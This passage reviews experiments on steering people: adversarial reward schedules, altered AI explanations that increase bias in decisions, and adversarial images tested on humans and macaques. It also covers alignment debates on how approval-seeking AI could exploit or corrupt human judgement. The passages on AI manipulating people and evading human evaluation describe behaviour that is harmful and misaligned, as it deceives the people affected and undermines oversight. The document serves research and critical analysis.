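The second experiment tested response inhibition. People saw a shape on each of 350 turns and had to press the space bar quickly, except on 35 of them, when the shape meant "don't press". The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It had trained on a model of 770 people and, unlike in the first game, received no information about how the current player was doing. It spread the "don't press" turns over the task but placed more of them near the end, when people made more mistakes. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order. The effect is small, but the adversary had little control over the task, and the same fixed order worked on people it had not trained on.

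The third experiment used a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and sends some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee. One version of the adversary, which faced 209 people, was designed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people were investing more, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee whose repayments were random.

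Another version of the adversary, tested on 155 people, was designed to make the two players' total earnings equal. If the investor sends 10 of the 20 units, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, which leaves both players with 20 for the round. If the investor sends fewer than 5, no repayment can make the round equal, because the investor has kept more than the trustee receives. The fair adversary therefore made high repayments in the early rounds to encourage larger investments, and later repaid in proportion to what people sent. It left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the random trustee or the selfish adversary did.

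The fair version shows that the method is neutral, since it predicts how people will respond and steers them towards whatever result its designer has chosen. Many investors would presumably be content with the fair adversary even after learning how it worked, so it would not be a cognitive exploit by the definition used here. The selfish version probably would be, although a skilled human cheat could use the same strategy.

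Li and Yin's *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) applied a similar approach to tasks closer to everyday work. People judged, for example, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a text was toxic. An AI system gave them a recommendation and showed how much each piece of information had counted towards it. Li and Yin trained networks to predict how these explanations affected people's decisions, using data from 42 to 80 people for each of four tasks. They then searched for altered explanations that would push new participants towards a target answer, while leaving the recommendation unchanged.

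When the goal was to increase bias by sex, race or political leaning, decisions became significantly less fair in three of the tasks, by at least one of two measures. When the goal was accuracy, decisions improved in three tasks. Participants rated the altered explanations about as clear, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice the manipulation, but no one had warned the participants to look for it, so the ratings show how people react when they have no reason to be suspicious.

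### Models against hunches

The game with two squares came from a contest. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to design reward schedules for the game, to find out which of two approaches would work better. *Choice architects* work from general psychological principles, such as the strength of first impressions. *Choice engineers* use a mathematical model that predicts each choice, and search for the schedule that steers the model best.

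The static and dynamic tracks were separate competitions. In the static track, entrants fixed the sequence of rewards in advance. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ sequences satisfy the rule of 25 rewards per option, too many to test on people, so an accurate model would be a great help. In the dynamic track, entrants submitted a program that could react to each player's choices. The organizers recruited players online and assigned more of them to schedules that were doing well. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the entrants, puts the total at 3,521 players.

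Before the contest, Dan and Loewenstein had shown in simulations that a reward schedule designed with a model of choice could steer players better than an intuitive one, but could do worse if the model was wrong. Against simulated players who followed the Q-learning formula, a simple intuitive schedule (the target's rewards first, the other option's last) drew 55% of choices to the target. A fixed schedule designed for that formula drew 64%, and an adaptive one drew 70%. A fixed schedule designed for a different model of choice drew only 53%.

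*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that choice engineering was the most successful method in the contest. Technion UK (2025) presented the result as evidence that mathematical models can influence decisions more effectively than intuition. But *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that a program based on a psychological hunch beat every other entry in both tracks.

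Their program was RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". According to *Behind RaCaS*, the idea came from testing schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. The designers guessed that people enjoy finding a pattern and would stay with an option to follow it. In RaCaS, the target option gave rewards at regular intervals, which gradually lengthened and then shortened. If a player tried the other option, the pattern paused until the player returned. The program assigned most of the other option's rewards to turns when the player was likely to choose the target, and left the rest until the end. Across two nearly identical versions, 262 players chose the target 69.8% of the time.

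The two claims are compatible because they concern different tracks. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the organizers' 2023 preprint as a report on the static track, and the case for quantitative models appears to rest on that track. A fixed schedule built with a model of choice called CATIE won it. In this model, people sometimes explore, sometimes repeat their last choice, and sometimes follow a trend or go by what happened after similar recent outcomes. RaCaS won the dynamic track, where it could react to each player.

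The model's victory in the static track was also narrow. The RaCaS team had entered fixed schedules based on intuition, and the best of these drew about 64% of choices. The winner drew about 65%, judging by the reported gap between the two, which was not significant. Together with Dezfouli and colleagues' result, which came from the same game but not from the contest, these results give one example of each combination.

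| Basis of the design | Fixed in advance | Reacts to the player |
|---|---|---|
| Model of choice | about 65% (static winner) | 70% (Dezfouli and colleagues) |
| Psychological hunch | about 64% | 69.8% (RaCaS) |

Reacting to the player added about five percentage points, while basing the design on a model rather than a hunch made almost no difference. The comparison is rough because the four groups of players were not all part of one experiment. Still, it suggests that the 2025 claim for quantitative models is too strong if it means that models work better than intuition in general. Models do have the advantage of being reusable. Dezfouli and colleagues' method needed no special insight into any of their three games, whereas the idea behind RaCaS would have to be adapted for a trust game, if it could work there at all.

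RaCaS may also have succeeded for a different reason than its designers had in mind. Because the program hid the other option's rewards, the target seemed more rewarding to players, and even someone with no interest in patterns could have preferred it for that reason. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the appeal of a predictable pattern from a feeling of control or the effect of the rewards. An experiment could separate them by comparing regular and irregular schedules that led players to find the same number of rewards on each side.

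### Small stakes and unchanged goals

These choices had little effect on what players earned. Players in the contest received 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward they found. RaCaS players found about 25 rewards, roughly what they would have found by choosing at random. Those who had divided their choices fairly evenly between the two options found 28, and the others found 24.6, a difference of about three cents. With so little to lose, few players would have had much reason to think about what the program was doing.

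Influence that works in a tightly controlled game may also weaken elsewhere. A *nudge* changes how a choice looks without removing options or changing the incentives much. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a review of nudge research in which the average effect almost disappeared after the reviewers adjusted for failed studies that were never published. Dark patterns can clearly have large effects, but other hidden influences may not.

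Players in the reward games wanted to earn money before they started and presumably still did at the end. The schedules depended on that goal, since a player who stopped caring about the rewards would have been much harder to steer. The schedules mostly changed players' beliefs about which option paid better, and their choices followed from those beliefs. Telling players that both options had exactly 25 rewards might have weakened the effect considerably, though the researchers did not try this. Similarly, the people who misread the double negative and those who gave up on refusing a plan showed no sign that their attitudes to privacy had changed.

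Repeated choices can eventually change what someone cares about, as they did for the hospice volunteer who started only to please a friend. A company that steers the same customers' choices for years might change what they care about without intending to. The experiments described here could not have detected this, because each lasted a single session and measured what people chose, not what they valued months later.

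## Images designed by neural networks and tested on people and monkeys (2018 to 2026)

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary for their reward games against a network that imitated people, then used it against real people. Vision researchers use the same approach, with object-recognition networks standing in for people. They search for a change to a photograph that alters the label a network gives it, then show the altered photograph to volunteers or monkeys. In the first such experiment on people, in 2018, researchers had to show the photographs very briefly to find a small effect. In 2023, altered photographs changed most of volunteers' answers.

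### A glimpse of an altered photograph

Elsayed and colleagues took two steps to make their altered images more likely to fool people. They searched for changes that fooled ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the outer parts of each image before the networks processed it, since human eyesight is sharp only near the centre of gaze. Each pixel's brightness could change by up to 32 of its 255 steps. Viewers could notice a change that large, but it generally didn't make a cat look like a dog to someone who had time to study the image.

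The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast random patterns. They then chose between two answers: dog or cat, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph, so that it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture. On two networks not used to find the patterns, the normal patterns worked between 57% and 89% of the time, and the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers.

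People also made slightly more mistakes with the normal patterns than with the flipped ones. Of the 35 people who judged dogs and cats, 22 did worse with the normal patterns. The first experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) had the same group sizes and apparently used the same data. The paper puts the average increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

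Elsayed and colleagues added trials in which neither answer was right, to rule out that people made more errors simply because the changes spoiled the pictures. A participant might see an aeroplane, altered towards "dog", and have to answer "dog" or "cat". People picked the targeted answer more often than chance would predict for all three pairs of classes, so the changes did push them towards that answer. The bias was clear in their quick answers but did not appear reliably in their slowest ones.

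The effect depended on haste, since people with unlimited time usually recognized the original object. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain has many feedback connections that their networks lack, and these may correct the error when there is time. Alternatively, unhurried people may be just as vulnerable as networks, but to different images, which a search on such networks cannot find. Veerabadran and colleagues report an untimed version of the dog and cat test that complicates both explanations. People still made errors on 13.5% of the images with normal patterns and 8.9% of those with flipped ones. The normal patterns may have covered parts of the animals that people needed to see, which may also explain some of the original effect.

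### Guessing the machine's answer

Some images look like nonsense to people, but a network confidently labels them as objects. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave 200 people 48 such images and told them that a machine had named each one. For each image, people saw the machine's label and a label taken from another image, and had to pick the machine's. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For example, most worked out that the machine had called a round golden blob a bagel rather than a pinwheel.

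People can often predict a network's mistakes without being fooled themselves. Someone who guesses "bagel" doesn't think the blob is a bagel. The clearest example is a later experiment in which Zhou and Firestone showed people handwritten digits that a network had misread after small alterations, and asked which digit the network had mistaken each one for. About 89% of participants beat chance, but the task only made sense because they could still read the original digit.

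In another version, people answered "What is this?" by choosing from 48 labels, with no mention of a machine. For 81% of the images, they chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. This is closer to a test of perception, but chance was only about 2%, so people could exceed chance and still choose a different label most of the time.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. They attributed it to people making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, with only a few answers to choose from. For example, colour can lead people to label an orange-yellow blob a bagel rather than a pinwheel, but it doesn't help when the other options are also orange-yellow. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement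 fell to near chance.

### Small biases without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for an effect on people who could take as long as they liked. They showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. One version of an omelette, for example, might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people had to pick the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the version that looked more like a truck. The omelette itself gives no reason to prefer either version, so even a slight influence from the alteration can show up.

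About 390 people took part online. When each pixel could change by at most 2 of 255 steps, they chose the version that the networks favoured on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to design the images chose that version on 85.3%. If the alteration decided some choices and a coin toss decided the rest, the alteration would account for 4% of people's choices (4% plus half of the remaining 96% is 52%) and about 71% of the network's.

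The bias grew with the maximum size of the alteration, which ranged from 2 to 16 steps, and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points. Two similar experiments, one of which used mirror-image patterns as a control, also found a bias. The alterations affected how much an omelette resembled a cat, but when people saw a single altered image and had to name the object, they made few mistakes, even at 16 steps.

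The network's design also mattered. When people compared images from two kinds of network, they tended to find those from *self-attention* networks, which relate distant parts of a picture to one another, more convincing than those from *convolutional* networks, which build up from small patches. The self-attention networks altered the photographs more along edges and, like people, relied more on shape. This supports the idea that transfer depends on features that people and networks share.

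### How a robustified network changed people's answers

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) obtained much larger effects by changing the network that guided the search. They compared an ordinary network with three robustified ones of the same design. Robustified networks resist tiny alterations, so the search has to alter larger or clearer patterns. If people use those patterns too, the images should affect them.

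The experiment used photographs of nine kinds of animal: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. In one part, the search altered each photograph to stop the network from recognizing the animal. In the other, it altered the photograph to make the network classify it as a chosen kind from the other eight. Neither search used responses from people.

Gaziv and colleagues set a perturbation budget for the whole picture rather than a limit on each pixel. Each picture consisted of 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1. To measure the total change, they squared the change to each value, added up the squares and took the square root. On this scale, turning a completely black picture white is a change of about 388, and two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. People can still recognize objects after random changes of up to about 30, so the main tests used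 30 as the limit. Spread evenly, a change of 30 moves each value by 30 ÷ 388, or about 0.08. That is roughly 20 of 255 brightness steps, which is less than Elsayed and colleagues allowed.

The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen and then nine buttons in random positions. The researchers did not flash patterns after the picture to interrupt the viewer, and they set no time limit for answering. They used trials with plain triangles and circles to measure how often each person answered carelessly, and adjusted the results accordingly.

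When the best robustified network guided the search, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. With the ordinary network, changes within the same budget had little effect. When the search targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, did not raise the rate.

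The method also worked with other starting images, reaching 51% with pictures of the same animals from another source, 55% with arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% with random noise. It worked somewhat less well for new animal categories that the network had no label for. For these, the search moved the network's internal features for the picture towards the average features of 60 photographs of the new animal.

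The disruption was about the same for exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds, whereas longer viewing had protected people in the 2018 experiment. People typically needed about twice as large a change as another robustified network of the same type to be disrupted equally. Gaziv and colleagues call these nearby changes "wormholes" because a short step in pixels leads to a very different category. They do not claim that every photograph has one for every category, and the 60% figure suggests that some targets cannot be reached at this budget.

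### Whether people were fooled

If someone paints a cat's face over a photograph of a dog, a viewer who answers "cat" hasn't made a mistake. The altered photographs may similarly have added enough of the target animal to change what the picture showed. Elsayed and colleagues could answer this objection because their changes usually left the original object recognizable to anyone with time to look. Gaziv and colleagues scored answers against the animal in the original photograph, but they showed the pictures for only 800 milliseconds, so their results don't show what a viewer with more time would say.

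The budget does not settle the question, because it limits the total change in pixel values, and a drawing can be recognizable without changing many pixels. Changing one colour value by 0.3 uses 0.3² = 0.09 of the total of 30² = 900, so the budget allows 10,000 such changes. At three colour values per pixel, that is about 3,300 pixels, enough for a line three pixels wide and five times as long as the picture's side. A person could use that line to outline a fish, which would be an ordinary drawing rather than a hidden exploit.

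The comparison with blended photographs does show that the search was efficient, since most ways of adding a cat to a picture of a dog would reach the limit on changes to the image long before anyone noticed a cat. The robustified network probably found the few features that matter most to people and worked them into whatever was already in the picture. In a further test, the search aimed at two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird, and often combined their features instead of putting them in separate parts of the image. This is impressive control over perception, but it works largely by adding features that people can see.

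A simple follow-up would be to give people unlimited time with the altered picture and ask them to describe everything in it. If they described a dog with a few odd smudges, the earlier answer of "cat" would have been a mistake. If they described a cat, or a strange mixture, the alteration would have changed what the picture shows.

These experiments also don't refute Wichmann and Geirhos's conjecture about the bananas and the crocodile. Their limit of 1% per pixel is about 3.9 on Gaziv and colleagues' scale, roughly an eighth of the limit used for the main results. Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest alterations fall within the 1% limit, but they only affected which of two pictures people thought looked more like a cat.

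### Steering neurons in monkeys

Experiments on monkeys can show what an altered image does inside the visual system. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Yuan and colleagues trained a network to match face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter images towards a chosen category. Monkeys and people both responded as predicted, but the alterations were obvious.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to control particular groups of neurons with much subtler changes. Three macaques had electrodes implanted in the inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the brain's pathway for recognizing objects. Each experiment took two days and used about ten recording sites, each picking up several neurons.

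1. On the first day, a monkey viewed more than 10,000 photographs, each shown twice, while the electrodes recorded its responses.
2. Overnight, the researchers fitted a robustified network to predict how each site would respond. They used it to search for changes to new photographs that would raise the activity of chosen sites and leave the others alone.
3. On the second day, they showed the same monkey the original and altered photographs, typically about 40 times each and in random order.

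The researchers measured the results in standard deviations of a site's normal responses, which span about four standard deviations across ordinary photographs. The altered photographs moved activity in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the size of the unintended effects. At one site, ordinary photographs produced between 54 and 294 nerve impulses per second, while the altered ones averaged 514. Like Tinbergen's striped rod, these images drew a stronger response than anything natural in the test, but most of them looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers.

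The team also imitated natural viewing by photographing twelve scenes with a smartphone and showing the monkeys sequences of eight close-ups from each, as if their eyes were moving around the scene. The effects were about as large as before. In one demonstration, the team chose which sites to activate for each sequence so that a chart of the responses formed the logo of their university, MIT.

However, the network generally predicted stronger and cleaner effects than the electrodes recorded. Before the monkey tests, the researchers also used it to look for a fixed pattern that would have the desired effect when added to any photograph. The network predicted that such a pattern would have no net effect, so they had to compute a new one for each picture and each goal. They did not test a fixed pattern on the monkeys, so it is only a prediction that none would work.

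The experiment controlled about ten sites in a region with roughly ten million neurons, and no one tested whether the monkeys saw anything different. If the changes to the images were almost invisible, they may have altered the neurons' activity a lot but the monkeys' perception very little. Strong control of some neurons is therefore not evidence of strong control of experience, let alone of behaviour.

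### Good predictions and poor control

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary and robustified networks directly in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, using recordings from face-selective areas in two macaques. Both types of network predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to create series of images meant to gradually raise or lower activity at a recording site, and showed them to the monkey the next day.

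In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and actual responses was 0.855 for the robustified network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In the second, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The robustified network's images emphasized whole outlines of faces, while the ordinary network's relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

In 2026 the group followed this with a larger comparison of networks. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. Networks that predicted neurons' responses well could not always control them, and those that failed tended to produce fine-grained image changes that had little effect on the neurons. Some networks that could not make effective images could still predict which images from other networks would work.

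Their explanation is that fine texture varies little among natural photographs. Suppose a neuron responds to coarse shapes with a weight of 1 and ignores texture. A model fitted to recordings might get the shape weight right but wrongly give texture a weight of 3. If texture varies only a twentieth as much as shape, the wrong weight adds an error of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 to a signal that varies by 1. The model's predictions for natural photographs would still correlate at 0.99 with the real responses.

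The mistake becomes serious when someone uses the model to design an image. The search changes shape and texture in proportion to their weights in the model, so it mostly changes texture. For each unit of change, the model predicts that the neuron's response will rise by √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. The real neuron responds only to the change in shape, so its activity rises by about 0.3. A model can therefore pass every test on ordinary images and still be almost useless for controlling the neuron.

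### Experiments on models of the brain

This problem affects studies that optimize images for a model of the brain and never record from a new subject. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used TRIBE v2, a network that predicts the activity a scanner would measure across the surface of the brain. They searched for an image to maximize predicted activity in an area that responds to faces. The result had eyes, a nose and a mouth in distorted arrangements, and the model predicted about four times as much activity for it as for a photograph of a face (0.339 against 0.080). They call this image a super-stimulus, but they did not scan anyone viewing it.

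*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) gives a reason to doubt such predictions. McNeal and Ratan Murty fitted networks to stored brain scans of four people. With the ordinary networks, changes too small for a person to notice could push the predicted response to a face far outside its normal range. A change found on one ordinary model usually failed on the others, which suggests that it exploited flaws in that model. Changes found on robustified models transferred better. They did not test any of the changes on a living brain either, so they offer them as predictions for future experiments.

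*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses or generates pictures to bring about a target pattern in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from the scalp. In the main tests of searching and generating, the "brain" was a network that the researchers had fitted to stored EEG recordings from ten people, so those results are not evidence that the system steered anyone's brain. Living participants took part in two other tasks. One used their EEG in a mental-matching exercise, and the other tried to influence their emotions but was guided by their own ratings rather than by brain activity.

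This kind of test can be done on people. An abstract from the conference session *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* reports that researchers generated images to activate particular areas of the visual system, then scanned 12 new people while they looked at the images. The images activated the intended areas more selectively than natural photographs did. Because the images were entirely new, the result concerns what those areas respond to, not how small a change to an image can affect them.

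### Where robustified networks and people disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robustified networks are good substitutes for human vision, as the experiments of 2023 and 2025 had suggested. They searched for images on which four of the best robustified classifiers confidently disagreed, so that one would label an image as, say, a lion and another would label it as a race car. An image generator produced the candidates, which kept them fairly object-like, but they did not have to stay close to an existing photograph.

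The researchers made 1,008 images, 168 for each of the six possible pairs of networks. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each image. Each of the four networks predicted individual people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority answer from the other viewers predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

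The experiment's design partly guarantees the figure of about 50%. The two networks always gave opposite answers and people had to choose one of them, so each choice that matched one network contradicted the other, and the four scores had to average about 50%. But one network could still have scored much higher than the others. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, a network that matched people scored at least 85%. None of the four came close to that, so none was much nearer to human vision than the others on the images on which they disagreed.

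A better measure of the gap comes from 17 other robustified networks that played no part in creating the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that resisted attacks better did not agree with people noticeably more often. The images were unusually difficult, selected because similar networks disagreed about them, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

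This result is compatible with the 2023 experiment. Adversarial training only makes a network's answers stable under small changes to ordinary photographs. Nothing in the training makes its categories match a person's when the changes are larger. The two studies also used different kinds of images. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo made images with one network and found that people often agreed with its answers, which requires only that the network and people share some important features. Reznik and colleagues made images on which pairs of networks disagreed, which exposes the features that the networks don't share with people.

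An attacker could use a robustified network as a useful but unreliable stand-in for human viewers. Some of the images it finds will use features that people also rely on, and these should affect people too. Others will exploit the network's errors and have no effect on people. The attacker can't tell the two kinds apart from the network's confidence, so they have to test the images on people or use several networks that make different errors.

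Transfer also can't reveal weaknesses that only people have. Reznik and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own adversarial examples, undiscovered because nobody can search an individual brain the way researchers search a network. The two-day experiments on macaques come closest to such a search, but they required implanted electrodes and more than 20,000 image presentations to fit a model of about ten sites.

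### Why control of recognition is not control of belief or value

A volunteer who sees an altered picture of a dog and calls it a cat has misperceived that one picture and perhaps briefly held a false belief about it. Seeing the original would correct that belief. Nothing suggests that the volunteer afterwards thinks differently about dogs or cares about them less.

The experiments could not have detected such a lasting change, because they measured responses within seconds or, in the monkeys, within a fifth of a second. The macaque experiment also depended on the effects being short-lived. It mixed original and altered photographs at random and compared the responses, and that comparison would have been unreliable if an altered image had changed how the neurons responded to later ones.

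Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues both worry that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the politician look more or less trustworthy. None of these experiments tested this. An effect of a few percentage points might matter in a close election, since millions of people could see the photograph. But the alteration would work through voters' existing wish for a trustworthy leader, much as reward schedules work through players' wish for money. Voters could also compare their impression with the politician's record.

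The macaque researchers raise a more direct possibility, that subtle images might one day influence brain areas involved in emotion and decisions without much change in what a person sees. The inferior temporal cortex connects to such areas, including the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, but the researchers did not record from either. They call the idea speculative and hope it could benefit people. Even if it worked, changing someone's mood while they look at a screen would be very different from changing what they value. To test for a change in values, researchers would have to show altered images to one group and the originals to another, then compare what the two groups cared about weeks after the last image.

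## The argument that human values fail on unusual inputs (2016 to the present)

The claim that an input could lastingly replace one of a person's values rests mainly on an analogy with machine learning. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, have debated this analogy online since 2016. Many alignment methods rely on people to judge how a system behaves, so a weakness in human judgement can become a weakness in the system.

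### Attacks on cooperative people

In October 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described this problem for systems trained to earn human approval. People judge some inputs surprisingly badly, perhaps because of a trick, a threat or a faulty display. A system that searches hard for whatever wins the most approval will probably find those inputs, and one that imitates people will copy their bad judgements too.

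In another post, Christiano defined an *attack* as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. The agent can be a person or a group, and cooperating means being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. He distinguished attacks from random lapses. If a man feels an irresistible urge to do harm on one day in a million, a team of ten copies of him is safe, because the other nine can correct the one who has the urge. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the work, it would persuade all ten copies who saw it.

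Christiano proposed measuring an agent's weakness by how hard it is to find a bad input. Counting failures on random inputs would be misleading, as it is for image classifiers. In his tentative formula, a person draws messages at random, using every method they can think of that isn't deliberately harmful, and a message's complexity is −log₂ of the probability of drawing it. A message that comes up once in 1,024 draws has 10 bits of complexity, and one that comes up once in about a million has 20. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of draws needed to find the message. Christiano was sure that someone would find a better formula.

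The measure suggests a defence. A group can split a hard question into simpler ones so that no member sees the whole, and an attacker then needs a message that still does harm after the group has split it up. For example, "When did this happen?" might come up in an inquiry into the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. It counts as simpler than these larger questions because many of them lead to it, so it comes up more often than any one of them. Christiano hoped that a group could keep splitting questions until every piece was simpler than the simplest attack on one person. The group would lose some abilities, since no member could translate a sentence by reading all of it. He later added that his particular method of splitting questions could not work on its own.

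An attack in this sense doesn't have to change anyone's values. A threat or a false report can stop someone from cooperating even if they still care about the same things. A true report that the project is hurting people can have the same effect, and in that case refusing to cooperate would be right. Christiano's measure can show how easily messages change what people do, but judging which of those changes are mistakes requires another standard.

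### Dai's analogy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on digital currency, applied the idea to values in December 2018. Evolution and upbringing shaped people's value judgements in a limited range of situations, much as a network is trained on a limited set of examples. Networks often fail when new inputs differ from their training data, a problem called *distributional shift*, and a search can find inputs on which they fail badly. Dai saw no reason to expect human value judgements to be different.

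Distributional shift can occur without an attacker. In one of Dai's examples, a player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, and whether it matters if they save it first, never intend to resume it, or know that identical creatures are living in another copy. Instincts formed among people and animals offer little guidance about saved copies. Leaving the game running could also be wrong, because it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

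Dai worried that AI systems built to help people could cause such failures by accident. They might give people so much power, or put them in such unfamiliar circumstances, that their moral development could not keep up. They might invent irresistible pleasures, like stronger versions of today's games and social media. A system asked for help with a moral question might sincerely offer a persuasive but wrong argument. Even an honest attempt to find out what people most want could become a search for inputs that fool them.

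Suppose an AI system scores a million options by a person's first reaction to each, which equals the option's real value to them plus an error. The real values have a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 999,000 familiar options and 5 for the other 1,000, which are strange. The top-scoring familiar option will typically score about 5.4 and be worth about 4.3, while the top-scoring strange option will typically score about 16.5 but be worth only about 0.6. A system that picks the option with the highest score will almost always pick a strange one, even though only one option in a thousand is strange.

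A system that knew how unreliable the strange ratings were could discount them and choose the familiar option. When a similar suggestion was put to Dai, he replied that a system cautious enough to avoid corrupting him might be unable to decide or might settle for poor choices, and a less cautious one might corrupt him despite trying hard not to. The calculation also depends on the assumption that each option has a real value to the person, which one of Dai's critics disputed.

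He also worried that people would use AI to change one another's values on purpose. He thought attackers would have the advantage because they have a clear goal to optimize and can check whether the target has accepted the new values or begun to act in the attackers' interest. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion, and no one knows how to write down the difference. Cutting off all contact would prevent manipulation, but it would also end the person's moral development.

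The attacker's task is harder than Dai suggested, because an attacker can easily check what a target does but not what the target values. An attacker who rewards people for saying the right things may get only conformity, as the Chinese government often seems to have done with thought reform. Dai's argument is stronger for attackers who only need the target to behave differently, but in that case the target's values may not have changed.

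Dai also claimed that simple values held with certainty would be easier to defend. Someone who cares only about the glory of their god, or about technological progress, sees no need for further moral development and can have an AI system block every message that might change their mind. Someone who is unsure what matters has to keep listening to such messages and so remains exposed to manipulation.

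This is plausible, but the protection comes from blocking messages, and certainty alone provides little. Cellmates in the Chinese prisons used missionaries' firm belief in unselfishness against them. People with fixed goals also need outside information to pursue them.

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, asked why Dai singled out values when competing AI systems could do many other kinds of harm, such as starting an arms race. Dai answered that such systems might be able to settle other conflicts by cooperating or merging, but the terms would reflect each side's strength beforehand, and people who were unsure of their values would be weaker. That answers Shah's question if the disadvantage is as large as Dai believed, but nobody has measured it. Shah wrote in his Alignment Newsletter that he would prefer to avoid such a contest, though he admitted that this seemed very hard.

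### Whether people can notice that their judgement is failing

Shah accepted that people's quick value judgements would often be badly wrong in unfamiliar circumstances. But he thought the analogy was weaker than it looked, because people can also reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their knowledge, so they should be able to notice when a case is unusual. He pointed out that human reasoning has coped well with environments very different from those it evolved in, whereas networks fail on inputs very close to their training data.

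Dai agreed that reasoning might eventually reach the right answer, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, but thought that it is often wrong for long periods and that perhaps only a few people reason well enough to get there. He thought that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. The check fails if both are wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want, or if one is confident enough to override the other. He also doubted that the check would work against a much stronger search than other people can carry out.

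Shah agreed on balance that some arguments probably work like adversarial examples, but he thought the case was less clear than for neural networks. That seems right. Noticing that a situation is strange helps against a strange image or an unfamiliar pleasure, but it does little against an argument whose steps all look ordinary. Noticing the strangeness also does not always remove the effect. Some readers of Roko's basilisk stayed frightened of the argument even though they thought it was silly.

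Dai suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where some people had already exploited others' reasoning. These are weaker evidence than they appear. The Nazi government controlled schools, newspapers and the police for years, which is very different from a small input. The Unification Church kept very few of the people who attended its workshops, and those who stayed did not obviously reason worse than those who left.

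Another commenter, cousin_it, reversed Shah's point and argued that reflection is dangerous and instinct is the safeguard. A person reasoning from a grand theory of society may conclude that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, while still feeling instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. Dai replied with the example of the game full of creatures, where instinct gives no reliable guidance. He concluded that reflection and instinct should check each other.

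Both examples are convincing, and they suggest that neither intuition nor reasoning should always override the other. Relying on both is safer only to the extent that they make different errors. Shah mentioned that combining several networks mostly fails to stop adversarial examples, because the same inputs tend to fool all of them. A person's instincts and reasoning work differently, but they were shaped by the same upbringing and so may share some errors.

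### What the analogy adds

Christiano asked what Dai's analogy added to the claim that some inputs make people behave badly by standards they would endorse. He accepted that claim and thought few people would deny it. He also agreed that reasoning well about values is hard, and much harder than manipulating them. But he thought the details of the problem and the possible solutions were quite different from those in machine learning, so the comparison did not help him much.

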